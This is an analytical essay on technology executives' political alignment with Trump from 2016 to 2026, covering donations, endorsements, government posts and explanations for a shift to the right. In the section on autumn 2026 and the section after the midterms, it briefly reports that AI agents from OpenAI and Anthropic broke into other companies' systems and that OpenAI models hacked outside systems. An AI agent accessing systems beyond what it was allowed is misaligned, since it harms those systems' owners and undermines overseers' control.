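Some political money cannot be traced to a donor. Non-profits and shell companies that do not reveal their funders spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in the 2024 cycle, nearly twice the previous record, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. For 2026, Welch counted nearly $600 million in such contributions by late August.

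Even if all $600 million had come from billionaires who supported Democrats, Democrats would have received about $1.09 billion from billionaires, still less than the Republicans' $1.2 billion. In fact, much of the $600 million supported Republicans. The four main congressional super PACs took $197.7 million from allied groups with secret donors between January 2025 and June 2026, and Republicans benefited more, according to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors*.

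The result for technology donors is less certain. Excluding Musk, Republican technology donors gave $124.6 million more than Hoffman, a difference equal to only about a fifth of the undisclosed money. Secret gifts from a few technology billionaires could have erased or doubled that difference, depending on which party they supported.

Donors may also give to gain access to politicians or to protect a business. Riccardi reported that Zuckerberg began praising Trump after Trump threatened to imprison him, and then gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Rogelberg notes that Trump could help Musk complete a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, which Democrats had indicated they would examine closely. Both men had something to gain from Trump, but that does not prove they gave for that reason.

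The best general evidence suggests that business leaders mostly give to politicians they agree with. In *Avenues of Influence* (2016), Bonica found that corporate directors and executives usually put party and ideology ahead of a politician's power in Congress, even when they also seemed to want access. But his data end in 2012, when super PACs were new, and describe typical executives rather than people whose companies depend on one president's decisions.

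Donations made for access can also distort CFscores. Steel warns that executives who give to politicians they disagree with will look more moderate than they are. The error can be worse when the gift is large, because the method weights donations by size. A Democrat who has given $20,000 to liberal candidates and then gives $1 million to a pro-Trump committee for business reasons will look conservative, just as she would if she had sincerely changed her mind.

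The size of a gift also does not show how strongly a donor feels, although it does indicate how much the donor could try to influence the election. Musk's $474 million was less than 0.05 percent of his fortune of more than $1 trillion. A founder worth $2 million would give up the same share of her wealth by donating about $950.

Donations before the 2028 election will be a better test of motives, because Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Donors who mainly wanted access now have a reason to give to Democrats too, unlike those who came to believe in Republican policies. But a donor who stops giving to Republicans may have either changed their views or decided the money was wasted. According to Sataua, Musk said after the 2026 election that he felt "pretty foolish" about his political spending, and that remark fits either explanation.

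## What prominent executives and investors did from 2016 to 2026

Federal campaign finance records omit much of what technology leaders did for Donald Trump. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg loosened the rules on political speech on Facebook and Instagram, and the venture capitalist David Sacks became a White House adviser. Neither act appears in those records. Public acts also have exact dates, so researchers can tell who took sides before an election and who waited for the result.

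### Four grades of alignment

The executives whom news reports often describe collectively as having "embraced" Trump did very different things. Their actions fall into four levels.

| Grade | Typical acts | Examples from 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Meetings, dinners, praise, gifts to an inauguration | Tim Cook of Apple, Sundar Pichai of Google |
| Endorsement | Publicly backing a candidate before the vote | Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Sacks |
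| Financing | Large gifts to campaigns or super PACs | Musk, Andreessen, Horowitz |
| Office | A government post | Musk, Sacks |

Seeking access to a president is the weakest evidence of an executive's political beliefs, because the head of a large company has reasons to seek it from any president. A donation to an inauguration pays for ceremonies after the election, so it cannot help the candidate win. An endorsement is riskier, since the candidate may lose and the endorser's staff and customers may object. Someone who takes a government post gives up time and shares the blame for the administration's policies, but may also gain power over the rules for their own industry.

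Cook's record shows why seeking access to politicians needs its own category. In 2016 he hosted a fundraiser for Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, and two months later one for Hillary Clinton. He joined a White House advisory board on jobs in 2019, donated to Trump's second inauguration and attended it, and in August 2025 gave Trump a glass plaque on a gold base. Cook dealt with whoever held power, so his attendance at the inauguration is almost no evidence that he moved right.

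People do not always move through the grades in order. Greg Brockman of OpenAI became one of the largest Republican donors of the 2026 elections without having campaigned for Trump in 2024. A government role can also be non-partisan. In June 2025, for example, the US Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology.

### 2016 to 2023

Peter Thiel was almost the only leading figure in Silicon Valley who openly supported Trump in 2016. He spoke at the Republican convention that July, donated money in October and later joined Trump's transition team. About 145 technologists and investors, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter that called Trump "a disaster for innovation". Supporting him could hurt a person's standing in the industry. Palmer Luckey, who had sold his virtual-reality company, Oculus, to Facebook,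 gave money to a pro-Trump group and apologised after a news site reported it. He left Facebook six months later.

Several of Trump's later allies opposed him in 2016. Andreessen endorsed Clinton and said the idea of choking off immigration made him sick to his stomach. Sacks donated to her campaign. Musk has said he voted for Clinton and, in 2020, for Joe Biden. Sam Altman, then the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, compared Trump's rise to events in Germany in the 1930s.

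Not all of these leaders came from the left, however, as Andreessen and Sacks had both supported the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, in 2012. Their vote for Clinton in 2016 may have been more a rejection of Trump than a commitment to the Democrats. If so, their move in 2024 was partly a return to the Republicans.

Technology executives gained access to Trump soon after his election. In December 2016, Musk, Cook, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir were among those who met him at Trump Tower. Musk also joined two of his business councils, but resigned in June 2017 because he disagreed with Trump's decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement.

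In 2020 a few more leaders helped Trump. Larry Ellison of Oracle, who had supported Bill Clinton in the 1990s, lent his estate for a fundraiser. Thiel stayed out of the campaign. After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended his accounts, and Sacks said that Trump had disqualified himself from national office. Doug Leone, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, withdrew his support for Trump but endorsed him again in June 2024.

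Musk made the first major public break with the Democrats in May 2022, when he announced that he could no longer support them and would vote Republican. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending*, also writes that Musk stopped supporting Democrats that year. Musk bought Twitter that October and restored Trump's account in November. Meanwhile, Thiel was paying for much of the Ohio Senate campaign of J. D. Vance, a former employee of his investment firm.

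Musk and Sacks had broken with the Democrats and were part of the tech right a year before they endorsed Trump. In May 2023, they hosted the online launch of Ron DeSantis's campaign against Trump for the Republican nomination.

### The endorsements of 2024

Trump's best-known endorsements from the industry came within six weeks.

- **June 6:** Sacks and another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, held a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's home in San Francisco. Sacks endorsed him the same day.
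- **July 13:** Musk endorsed Trump shortly after a gunman wounded him at a rally in Pennsylvania.
- **July 15:** Trump chose Vance as his running mate.
- **July 16:** Andreessen and Horowitz explained on their podcast why they would support Trump, mainly by discussing policy towards start-ups.

Sacks took more of a risk than those who followed. A New York jury had convicted Trump of 34 felonies a week before the fundraiser, and San Francisco is one of the most Democratic cities in the country. By mid-July, some Democrats wanted Biden to withdraw because he had debated so badly, and Trump was the favourite, so even someone who only wanted to back the winner had good reason to endorse him.

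Kamala Harris replaced Biden within a week of the podcast, and the race tightened. Musk became more involved, paying for a canvassing operation and appearing at rallies, where he called himself "dark MAGA", after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". He could hardly have been hedging, because a Harris victory would have left him very vulnerable. Horowitz hedged, or at least divided his loyalties, telling his staff in October that he and his wife would also give to groups supporting Harris, whom they had known for more than ten years.

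Thiel did less for Trump in 2024 than in 2016. He told an audience in June that he would vote for Trump if someone held a gun to his head, but would not donate to Trump's super PAC.

Zuckerberg, Bezos and Altman endorsed nobody. Zuckerberg praised the way Trump raised his fist after the shooting, and in August he wrote to a Republican committee chairman that the Biden administration had been wrong to press Meta to remove posts about Covid-19. In October, Bezos stopped The Washington Post, which he owns, from publishing an endorsement of Harris that its editorial staff had drafted. He argued in a column that such endorsements change few votes and make newspapers look biased. His argument is respectable, but the timing, eleven days before the election, made the decision look like a favour to Trump, and well over 200,000 readers cancelled their subscriptions.

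### From the inauguration to the quarrel with Musk

Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos, Pichai, Cook and Altman attended Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025. Hours later, Musk told a rally of Trump's supporters, "It is thanks to you that the future of civilization is assured" (Barrow, 2026, *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand after Republicans' midterm election*). Unlike the others, he then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and spending.

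Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026), singled out the two men as right-leaning technology figures who took formal roles. Both started as part-time "special government employees", which let them keep their private businesses. Andreessen took no such post, but he said that after the election he spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where he helped interview candidates for administration jobs.

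In the first ten days of January 2025, Zuckerberg promoted Joel Kaplan, a former official in George W. Bush's White House, to run Meta's global policy and put Dana White, a friend of Trump, on its board. He also ended the company's use of outside fact-checkers in the United States and closed its main diversity programmes. He described the election as "a cultural tipping point" towards free speech. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's past threats, Trump said he "probably" was.

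Zuckerberg had defended free expression in similar terms in a 2019 speech, so he may well have believed in the policy. But the timing suggests that he adopted it when he did because of the change of president.

In February, Bezos announced that the Post's opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views for others to publish. The opinion editor resigned. Neither principle is specific to the populist right, and Trump's tariffs conflict with free markets, so the announcement is better evidence that Bezos favours business than that he became a Trump supporter.

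Altman came closer to a public conversion. The day after the inauguration, he joined Trump at the White House to announce a large programme of data centres. The next day, he wrote that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him", though it is hard to tell how much his business interest in the programme influenced that statement. That July, he wrote that the Democrats had moved away from him and left him "politically homeless".

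Musk's alliance with Trump lasted until the summer of 2025. He left the government at the end of May, and on June 3 he called Trump's main tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would add to the federal debt. Two days later he claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with his companies. In July, Musk announced a new "America Party", but he never formed it. The two men shook hands in public in September, and by the next year Musk was again donating large sums to Republicans.

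Elon Musk's threat to leave the Republican Party carried less weight than his money, because American election rules make it very hard for a third party to win seats. His quarrel with Trump shows that he was willing to attack a sitting president who could cancel his contracts, which is difficult to explain if he supported Trump only to protect them.

### Immigration, tariffs and AI

The tech right and the populist right had argued over skilled immigration even before Trump took office. In December 2024 he named Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born investor at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, as an adviser on AI. Activists on the populist right objected to Krishnan's support for skilled immigration. Musk defended the H-1B visa, which lets companies bring in skilled foreign workers, and promised to go to war over it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called the visa a scam that hurt American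 workers.

Trump sided with Musk at the time, but in September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications. Large companies can pay that for an exceptional engineer, but start-ups often cannot, so the fee most hurt the businesses that Andreessen and Horowitz said they had endorsed Trump to help.

Tariffs also divided the two groups. When Trump announced taxes on imports from almost every country in April 2025, Musk said he hoped for free trade between Europe and the United States, and called Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro "dumber than a sack of bricks". Trump soon exempted smartphones and computers from some of the tariffs, which helped Apple, but Musk's public criticism did not change the general policy.

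The populists won an early vote on AI. Sacks favoured a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years, while Bannon and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed it. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. In December, Trump gave Sacks's side part of what it wanted by signing an executive order against state AI laws.

Vance tried to reconcile the technologists and the populists in a March 2025 speech at a conference organised by Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. He called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and argued that cheap labour was bad for both. When companies can move production abroad or hire low-paid immigrants, he said, they have less reason to invest in better machines. He said that if the government restricted both practices, employers would have to innovate, as the technologists wanted, and American workers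 would become more productive and earn more, which would satisfy the populists.

Vance's argument is a reasonable defence of tariffs and limits on low-paid immigration. It does little to settle the dispute over H-1B visas, because many engineers on those visas build the better machines. Vance also assumed that new technology makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Many populists doubted that this was true of AI, and their doubts grew as companies built data centres near their homes.

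### Leaders who did not move right

Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn supported Clinton, Biden and Harris in turn, and was still funding Democrats in 2026. But in July 2024 he said he hoped Harris would replace Lina Khan, who as chair of the Federal Trade Commission was trying to block more mergers. He held much the same mix of views as the founders in the 2017 survey, and stayed with the Democrats despite disliking the Biden administration's regulation.

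Many other technology leaders also supported Kamala Harris. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, signed the VCs for Kamala pledge. Reed Hastings of Netflix and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave to groups that supported her.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also supported Harris in 2024. He stayed away from Trump's inauguration and in June 2025 argued publicly against the ten-year limit on state AI laws. That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. The conflict grew in February 2026, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In a message to staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei said the administration was hostile partly because Anthropic had not given Trump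 money or "dictator-style praise". He apologised for its tone.

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence of independence, because the company lost government business over it. The refusal is weaker evidence of partisanship, since a Republican who objected to mass surveillance could have done the same, and Anthropic had worked willingly with the Pentagon until then.

### The White House events of autumn 2026

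On September 29, 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House. Afterward they stood behind him in the driveway while he took questions for about half an hour. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* lists Brockman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among the executives at the meeting. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) also lists Musk. Altman gave a speech at OpenAI's conference that day.

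Trump released a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It has four parts:

1. An outside evaluator checks whether a company's controls on its AI work.
2. A committee of independent board members receives the evaluator's reports.
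3. The company monitors its models during training and use, for example for hacking.
4. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so every company there had reason to prefer a voluntary agreement to a law.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The executives differed in their politics. They included Musk, one of the Republican Party's largest donors; Brockman, another large donor; Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman"; and several chief executives who had endorsed no one in the period.

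On October 8, Trump gave national medals to Musk, Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Dell and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, as Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Honours Six Tech Giants With National Medals* (2026) reported. Brin had joined his staff's protest against Trump in 2017. His acceptance of the medal showed that he no longer minded appearing beside Trump, though accepting a medal from a president is not an endorsement.

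### After the midterm elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). From January they would be able to compel executives to testify, and they had promised to investigate technology companies' dealings with the administration.

*Big Tech's Left Turn* (Passantino, 2026) reports that Musk urged his followers to "Vote red today!" and deleted the post within hours, once the scale of the Republican defeat was clear. Ten days later, two Democratic senators told him to preserve all records about cuts to his Starlink satellite service in Ukraine. On November 18, he said "I'm not MAGA" in an interview at a New York Times conference. He added that he was not sure what the word meant, but that he did not blindly follow Republican policies and saw good and bad in both parties.

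*Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses* (Commander, 2026) reported that Musk also called himself "ideologically quite moderate" and said he had spent the money to prevent a Democratic "supermajority" in the White House, Senate and House. That explanation is hard to accept, because the presidency was not on the ballot and Trump would hold it until 2029. Musk gave up the MAGA label and said he regretted the spending, but he did not endorse a Democrat or renounce any particular policy.

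Zuckerberg made no comparable statement, and the evidence for his move is a change of staff. Allen (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, reported that Kaplan announced on October 20 that he would leave. Passantino treats this as a gesture to the left by a company that expected a Democratic victory. But Dina (2026), in *Meta's policy chief Joel Kaplan will leave the company in 2027*, notes that Kaplan would stay into the new year. After 15 years, he may also have just wanted to go. Passantino's interpretation is made more plausible by Zuckerberg's promotion of Kaplan just before Trump's return, because a company that chooses its lobbyists to suit whoever governs would be expected to make both changes.

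Other companies did the same more openly. According to a Financial Times report summarized in *트럼프와 밀착했던 美 빅테크 '역풍'⋯공화당도 '거리두기'* (김, 2026), OpenAI had hired Jessica Schumer, a daughter of the Democratic Senate leader, and Meta and Palantir were recruiting lobbyists close to the party.

Karp went furthest in his public statements, telling Politico that he had been a Democrat his whole life and that Palantir's products were "essentially progressive". In the same interview, excerpted in Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026), he said the Democrats had improved enough in 2026 to win back his support in 2028. *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem* (Hilden, 2026) reports that Palantir had just hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, to advise it before possible congressional investigations.

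Karp's claim has some basis. He supported Clinton in 2016 and donated to Biden's re-election campaign. But Zhang (2026) points out in *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is "Progressive" Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto* that he also gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, in 2024. In the spring of 2026, he said that AI would reduce the power of "highly educated, often female voters, who vote mostly Democrat" (quoted in Passantino). Karp told Politico that he gives equally to both parties, but declined to disclose some of his donations. If he does give equally, his donations suggest a wish for access more than loyalty to either party.

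Altman's supposed move is the most doubtful. On election night he wrote that people should not "cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should limit progress in AI. Passantino calls the post a cryptic gesture to Democrats, but Altman named no party and had other reasons to write about control. Five weeks earlier, The New York Times had reported that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

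A better sign of Altman's independence came in January 2026, when Trump was still at the height of his power. After federal immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the agents were "going too far", but he praised Trump as a strong leader in the same message. His employees were angry about the killings, so saying nothing would also have caused him problems.

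Bezos also denied being an ally of Trump, saying that he had "worked with every president since Clinton", according to The Week's *Tech oligarchs* (2026). Of all these statements, his departs least from the speaker's earlier position, since he had never endorsed Trump, but it does not explain what he did at the Post.

Some Republicans wanted the separation as much as the executives did. 김 quotes the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, who said the party should send the technology moguls back to Silicon Valley, and the pro-Trump activist Amy Kremer, who complained that Republicans had gambled their majority on AI companies' money while ignoring their voters. The tech right could therefore lose its place in the party even if its members wanted to stay.

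Most of the investors who moved right in 2024 do not appear in these accounts of a retreat. Passantino does not name Andreessen, Horowitz, Sacks or Thiel. This fits the expectation that people who had mainly sought access would turn to the Democrats first. Musk is the exception to this expectation, because he had endorsed Trump, financed him and held office.

### Twelve leaders from 2016 to 2026

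The people with the most control over frontier AI companies did not shift politically as a group. Musk reached all four grades, and Brockman funded Republicans on a large scale. Zuckerberg and Pichai sought access, as did Altman for the most part, while Amodei opposed Trump in 2024 and later signed Trump's accord. Apart from Musk, the leaders who most clearly joined the tech right were investors who do not run a frontier AI company.

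In the table, "no known endorsement" means only that the person took no prominent public position. Several of the people with this label may have voted or given money quietly.

| Leader | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | Late 2026 | Control over a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Endorsed and financed Trump | Stayed out | Preferred Trump, gave him no money | No reported break with Trump | None |
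| Elon Musk | Voted for Clinton | Voted for Biden | Endorsed and financed Trump; held office in 2025 | Financed Republicans, then said he was "not MAGA" | Controls xAI |
| Marc Andreessen | Endorsed Clinton | No known endorsement | Endorsed and financed Trump | Financed Republicans | None, though his firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI |
| David Sacks | Gave to Clinton | No known endorsement | Endorsed Trump and raised money for him | Advising Trump on AI | None |
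| Alex Karp | Supported Clinton | No known endorsement | Gave to Biden's campaign and to MAGA Inc. | Calls himself a lifelong Democrat | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg | No known endorsement | No known endorsement | Praised Trump without endorsing him | Signed Trump's accord; policy chief leaving | Controls Meta |
| Jeff Bezos | Criticised Trump | No known endorsement | Stopped the Post's endorsement of Harris | Denies being Trump's ally | None, though Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic |
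| Sam Altman | Supported Clinton | Gave to a group supporting Biden | No known endorsement; gave to the inauguration | Wrote that people should keep control of AI | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Greg Brockman | No known endorsement | No known endorsement | No known endorsement | Financed Republicans | President of OpenAI |
| Sundar Pichai | No known endorsement | No known endorsement | No known endorsement | Attended the White House lunch | Chief executive of Google |
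| Dario Amodei | No known endorsement | No known endorsement | Supported Harris | Signed Trump's accord as "a start" | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Reid Hoffman | Supported Clinton | Supported Biden | Supported Harris | Financed Democrats | None since he left OpenAI's board in 2023 |

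## Explanations for the shift to the right

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024 on a 90-minute podcast, which they made partly for friends and relatives they knew would be upset. They mostly blamed the Biden administration's policies. Few other technology leaders have explained their reasons at such length. Observers have pointed instead to quarrels with left-wing employees, the influence of a few anti-democratic writers, or a wish to be close to whoever holds power.

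A person can have several of these motives at once. But the explanations lead to different predictions about who should have moved right, when, and whether they should have moved back after the Republican defeat of November 2026.

| Explanation | Who should move | When | What would bring them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | People whose businesses the Biden administration threatened | As its plans became known, from 2021 to 2024 | Lighter regulation from Democrats, or heavier from Republicans |
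| Culture and the workplace | Employers with rebellious staff; people angry about Covid rules or diversity policy | At the height of those disputes, about 2018 to 2022 | A change in the left's culture, which takes years |
| Ideas | Readers and associates of a few writers | Gradually, whoever is in office | A change of mind, but not an election result |
| Power | People with much to gain or lose from the government | When the likely winner is clear | A victory by the other party |

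### Cryptocurrency, antitrust and AI rules

According to Fortune (2024), the podcast's three main complaints were about taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. The complaint about cryptocurrency best fits the people who moved to the right. A bitcoin pays no interest or dividends, so its price depends on how many people and institutions want to hold it. Owners therefore have a direct stake in whether the government encourages banks and funds to buy it, as the economics writer Noah Smith pointed out in Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*. Biden's Securities and Exchange Commission sued cryptocurrency firms, Trump promised to help them, and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm had invested heavily in them. Fortune noted that the two investors left out the industry's own part in attracting this scrutiny. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in 2022 because of its founder's fraud.

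Antitrust policy was also a grievance for people who invest in start-ups, though a less obvious one. They hope that a start-up will become the next Google or be bought by a company like it. Under Biden, a company that grew that large could expect a lawsuit, and regulators had made acquisitions harder. In 2023 fewer venture-backed companies were sold or listed than in any other year of the decade, according to City Journal's *Tech for Trump*. The essay, which is sympathetic to the right, also attributes this to high interest rates, which made large investors less willing to take risks.

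Antitrust did not clearly divide the parties, though. Trump's first administration sued Google and Facebook in 2020, and Vance admired Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. Investors who cared mainly about mergers therefore had little reason to feel confident about a Trump-Vance administration.

Andreessen objected to Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests, but it did not require them to obtain a licence. Andreessen said it would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies that could afford to comply. Smith also thought the requirements were burdensome and doubted their value. In 2024, however, they applied only to models larger than any that start-ups were training, so Andreessen must have been worried mainly about the regulation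 that would follow.

Krugman sided with the regulators. He thought they were only treating technology like any other industry, and that its leaders were outraged because they considered themselves special.

*Is Silicon Valley Shifting Right, Or Just Toward Power?*, an essay in The Daily Economy, attributes the shift partly to electricity. AI companies need enormous amounts of it for their data centres, and Republicans were more willing to allow new gas and nuclear plants. This may explain why executives wanted good relations with Trump, but it doesn't explain which of them endorsed him, since the chief executives of Google and Microsoft made no endorsement even though their companies needed as much electricity as anyone.

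### The tax on unrealised gains

Andreessen called a tax proposal from Biden's Treasury "the final straw". Under the proposal, people worth more than $100 million would pay at least 25 percent of their income in tax each year, with unrealised gains (increases in the value of assets they had not sold) counted as income.

Suppose a founder has a salary of $250,000 and shares that are initially worth nothing. Investors then buy new shares at a price that values her company at $1.5 billion, and a year later others invest at twice that price. In its simplest form, the tax would work like this.

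| | First investment | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Her share of the company | 20% | 15% |
| Value of her shares | $300 million | $450 million |
| Gain not yet taxed | $300 million | $225 million |
| Tax at 25 percent | $75 million | $56 million |
| Part of her shares she must sell to pay it | One quarter | One eighth |
| Her share of the company afterwards | 15% | 13.1% |

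The founder's salary would fall far short of the tax bill, so she would have to sell shares each time their price rose. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and each sale would also reduce her voting power in the company. Andreessen concluded that nobody would start a company under such a tax when they could earn a good cash salary at Google, and that venture capital would end.

Under the Treasury's actual proposal, however, people with less than 20 percent of their wealth in assets that trade on a market could choose to leave their private shares out of the calculation until they sold them. They would then pay the usual tax on the gain, plus a charge of up to 10 percent of it. The founder in the example would owe nothing on her shares in either year, although she might pay an extra $30 million if she later sold them for $300 million. People who did not qualify could spread the first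 bill over nine years.

Most founders of private companies would therefore not have faced the forced sales that Andreessen described. Founders of listed companies would have faced large annual bills, but they could have sold their shares easily. Andreessen also expected later governments to lower the $100 million threshold and raise the rate. That is a reasonable worry, but it could apply to any tax on the rich.

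The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Biden first proposed a version of the tax in 2022, at 20 percent, and Congress did not pass it. A tax that had already failed is a surprising reason to change parties two years later, unless Andreessen expected Congress to be much more favourable to it in a second Biden term.

### What officials said about AI

Andreessen and Horowitz met Biden administration officials in May 2024. In their July podcast, Andreessen said the officials had told them that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, and could do the same to any area of mathematics that was taking AI in a bad direction.

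By December his account was more dramatic. He told the journalist Bari Weiss that AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist" and that the government planned to limit the technology to a few large companies under its control. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* reported that he told the podcaster Joe Rogan much the same.

Andreessen's account of his decision also changed. In July 2024 he said the tax had been the deciding factor. In a later interview, quoted by the anthropologist Roberto González in *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, he said that he and Horowitz had stood in the White House car park straight after the meeting and decided to support Trump. Both the tax and the meeting could have mattered, but by the time of the later interview Trump's victory had ended the prospect of the tax, and AI was the more topical grievance.

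Sam Altman disputed the alleged plan when Weiss asked him about it, saying "I don't think it's true," according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He had been in meetings with the administration and other AI companies, and said nobody had proposed anything of the kind. Altman had a reason to deny it, since OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies. But in the same answer he questioned whether the administration was competent enough for such a scheme, so he was not trying to make it look good.

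Other sources have not settled whether Andreessen's account is accurate. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that it was unknown how the other participants remembered the meetings, and that Biden's public measures on AI were milder than what Andreessen described. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that David Sacks called Andreessen's story "True" in March 2026. But Sacks made the comment while attacking Anthropic, which he said had hired the officials responsible, and he gave no sign of first-hand knowledge.

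An official probably did compare AI with nuclear physics, parts of which the American government had classified. The only evidence of a plan to abolish AI start-ups is Andreessen's account. His belief in such a plan could have influenced his vote even if he had misunderstood the officials.

### Employees, diversity policy and Covid

Andreessen also gives a cultural explanation in the interview that González quotes. He says that under an old arrangement he calls "the Deal", people admired entrepreneurs who got rich, gave money away, held liberal views on social issues and voted Democratic. In his view, graduates of the top universities ended it after about 2013, when they began to regard capitalism and technology as evil.

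Krugman called this "completely crazy". He cited a Brookings study in which confidence in technology companies fell among Americans of every age, race, gender, level of education and party. The study is good evidence that elite universities did not cause the public's hostility to the industry. But technology companies hire many graduates of those universities, so their executives may well have encountered a more radical form of that hostility at work.

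Smith, in Noahpinion, describes negative polarisation, in which people who face constant attacks from one side start to identify with the other. Progressives blamed Facebook for Trump's victory in 2016, and newspaper coverage of the industry became much more negative. Google cancelled some defence contracts after its employees protested in 2018. Some executives also resented diversity training and what they saw as public shaming on social media.

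City Journal adds the pandemic as an explanation, when some founders with young children fought teachers' unions that wanted to keep schools closed. It also argues that political attention shifted to issues on which many technology leaders disagreed with the left. Most still supported gay marriage and abortion rights, but by 2024 the loudest disputes were about affirmative action and gender identity. Musk said a California law on what schools tell the parents of transgender pupils was the final straw in his decision to move SpaceX's headquarters to Texas. The argument does not fit abortion well, however, because abortion became a much bigger issue after the Supreme Court ended the national right to it in 2022.

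The media scholar Nathan Schneider argues in *Tech’s Turn to Trump was a Labor Story* that these complaints distract from technology leaders' more ordinary motive for turning right, which was to gain more power over their workers. During Trump's first term, engineers who were hard to replace refused to build tools for the military and for immigration enforcement, and some walked out or joined unions. Executives then restricted the open staff meetings and chat channels where such protests started. After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he dismissed much of its staff, which made layoffs at other companies look moderate.

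Most founders in the 2017 survey wanted weaker unions, but most were also Democrats, so dislike of unions does not by itself explain a change of party. Employers had also regained their advantage over workers by 2023 through layoffs, without Trump's help. Smith similarly argues that companies can dismiss their diversity staff without a Republican president.

The labour explanation also doesn't match which leaders moved to the right. Most of those who shifted early were venture capitalists, whose firms employ few people. Google and Meta had some of the most rebellious employees in the industry, but their chief executives endorsed no presidential candidate in 2024. The explanation fits Musk better, since he ran large companies and fought openly with his staff.

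### Thiel, Yarvin, Andreessen and Karp

Some critics trace the turn to anti-democratic texts. In a 2009 essay, *The Education of a Libertarian*, Peter Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." By freedom he meant above all freedom from taxes and regulation, which he thought voters would never choose. He described a "deadly race between politics and technology" and hoped that people could escape politics through the internet, space travel and floating settlements at sea. He did not recommend taking over a political party, and he went against the essay's advice when he financed Trump in 2016 and Vance in 2022.

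Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who started a political blog in 2007, has gone further, arguing that democracy has failed and that a country should be run like a company, by a chief executive with almost complete power. He has proposed RAGE, short for "retire all government employees". González thinks Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was modelled on it, and notes that Thiel's and Andreessen's firms invested in Yarvin's start-up. But he acknowledges that none of the three men has openly embraced Yarvin's views on democracy. Investors often back programmers whose politics they don't share, and Republicans wanted to shrink the federal workforce long before Yarvin started his blog. The evidence that Yarvin influenced Vance is stronger. Vance was already a Republican when he mentioned Yarvin in a 2021 interview while arguing that Trump should fire mid-level civil servants.

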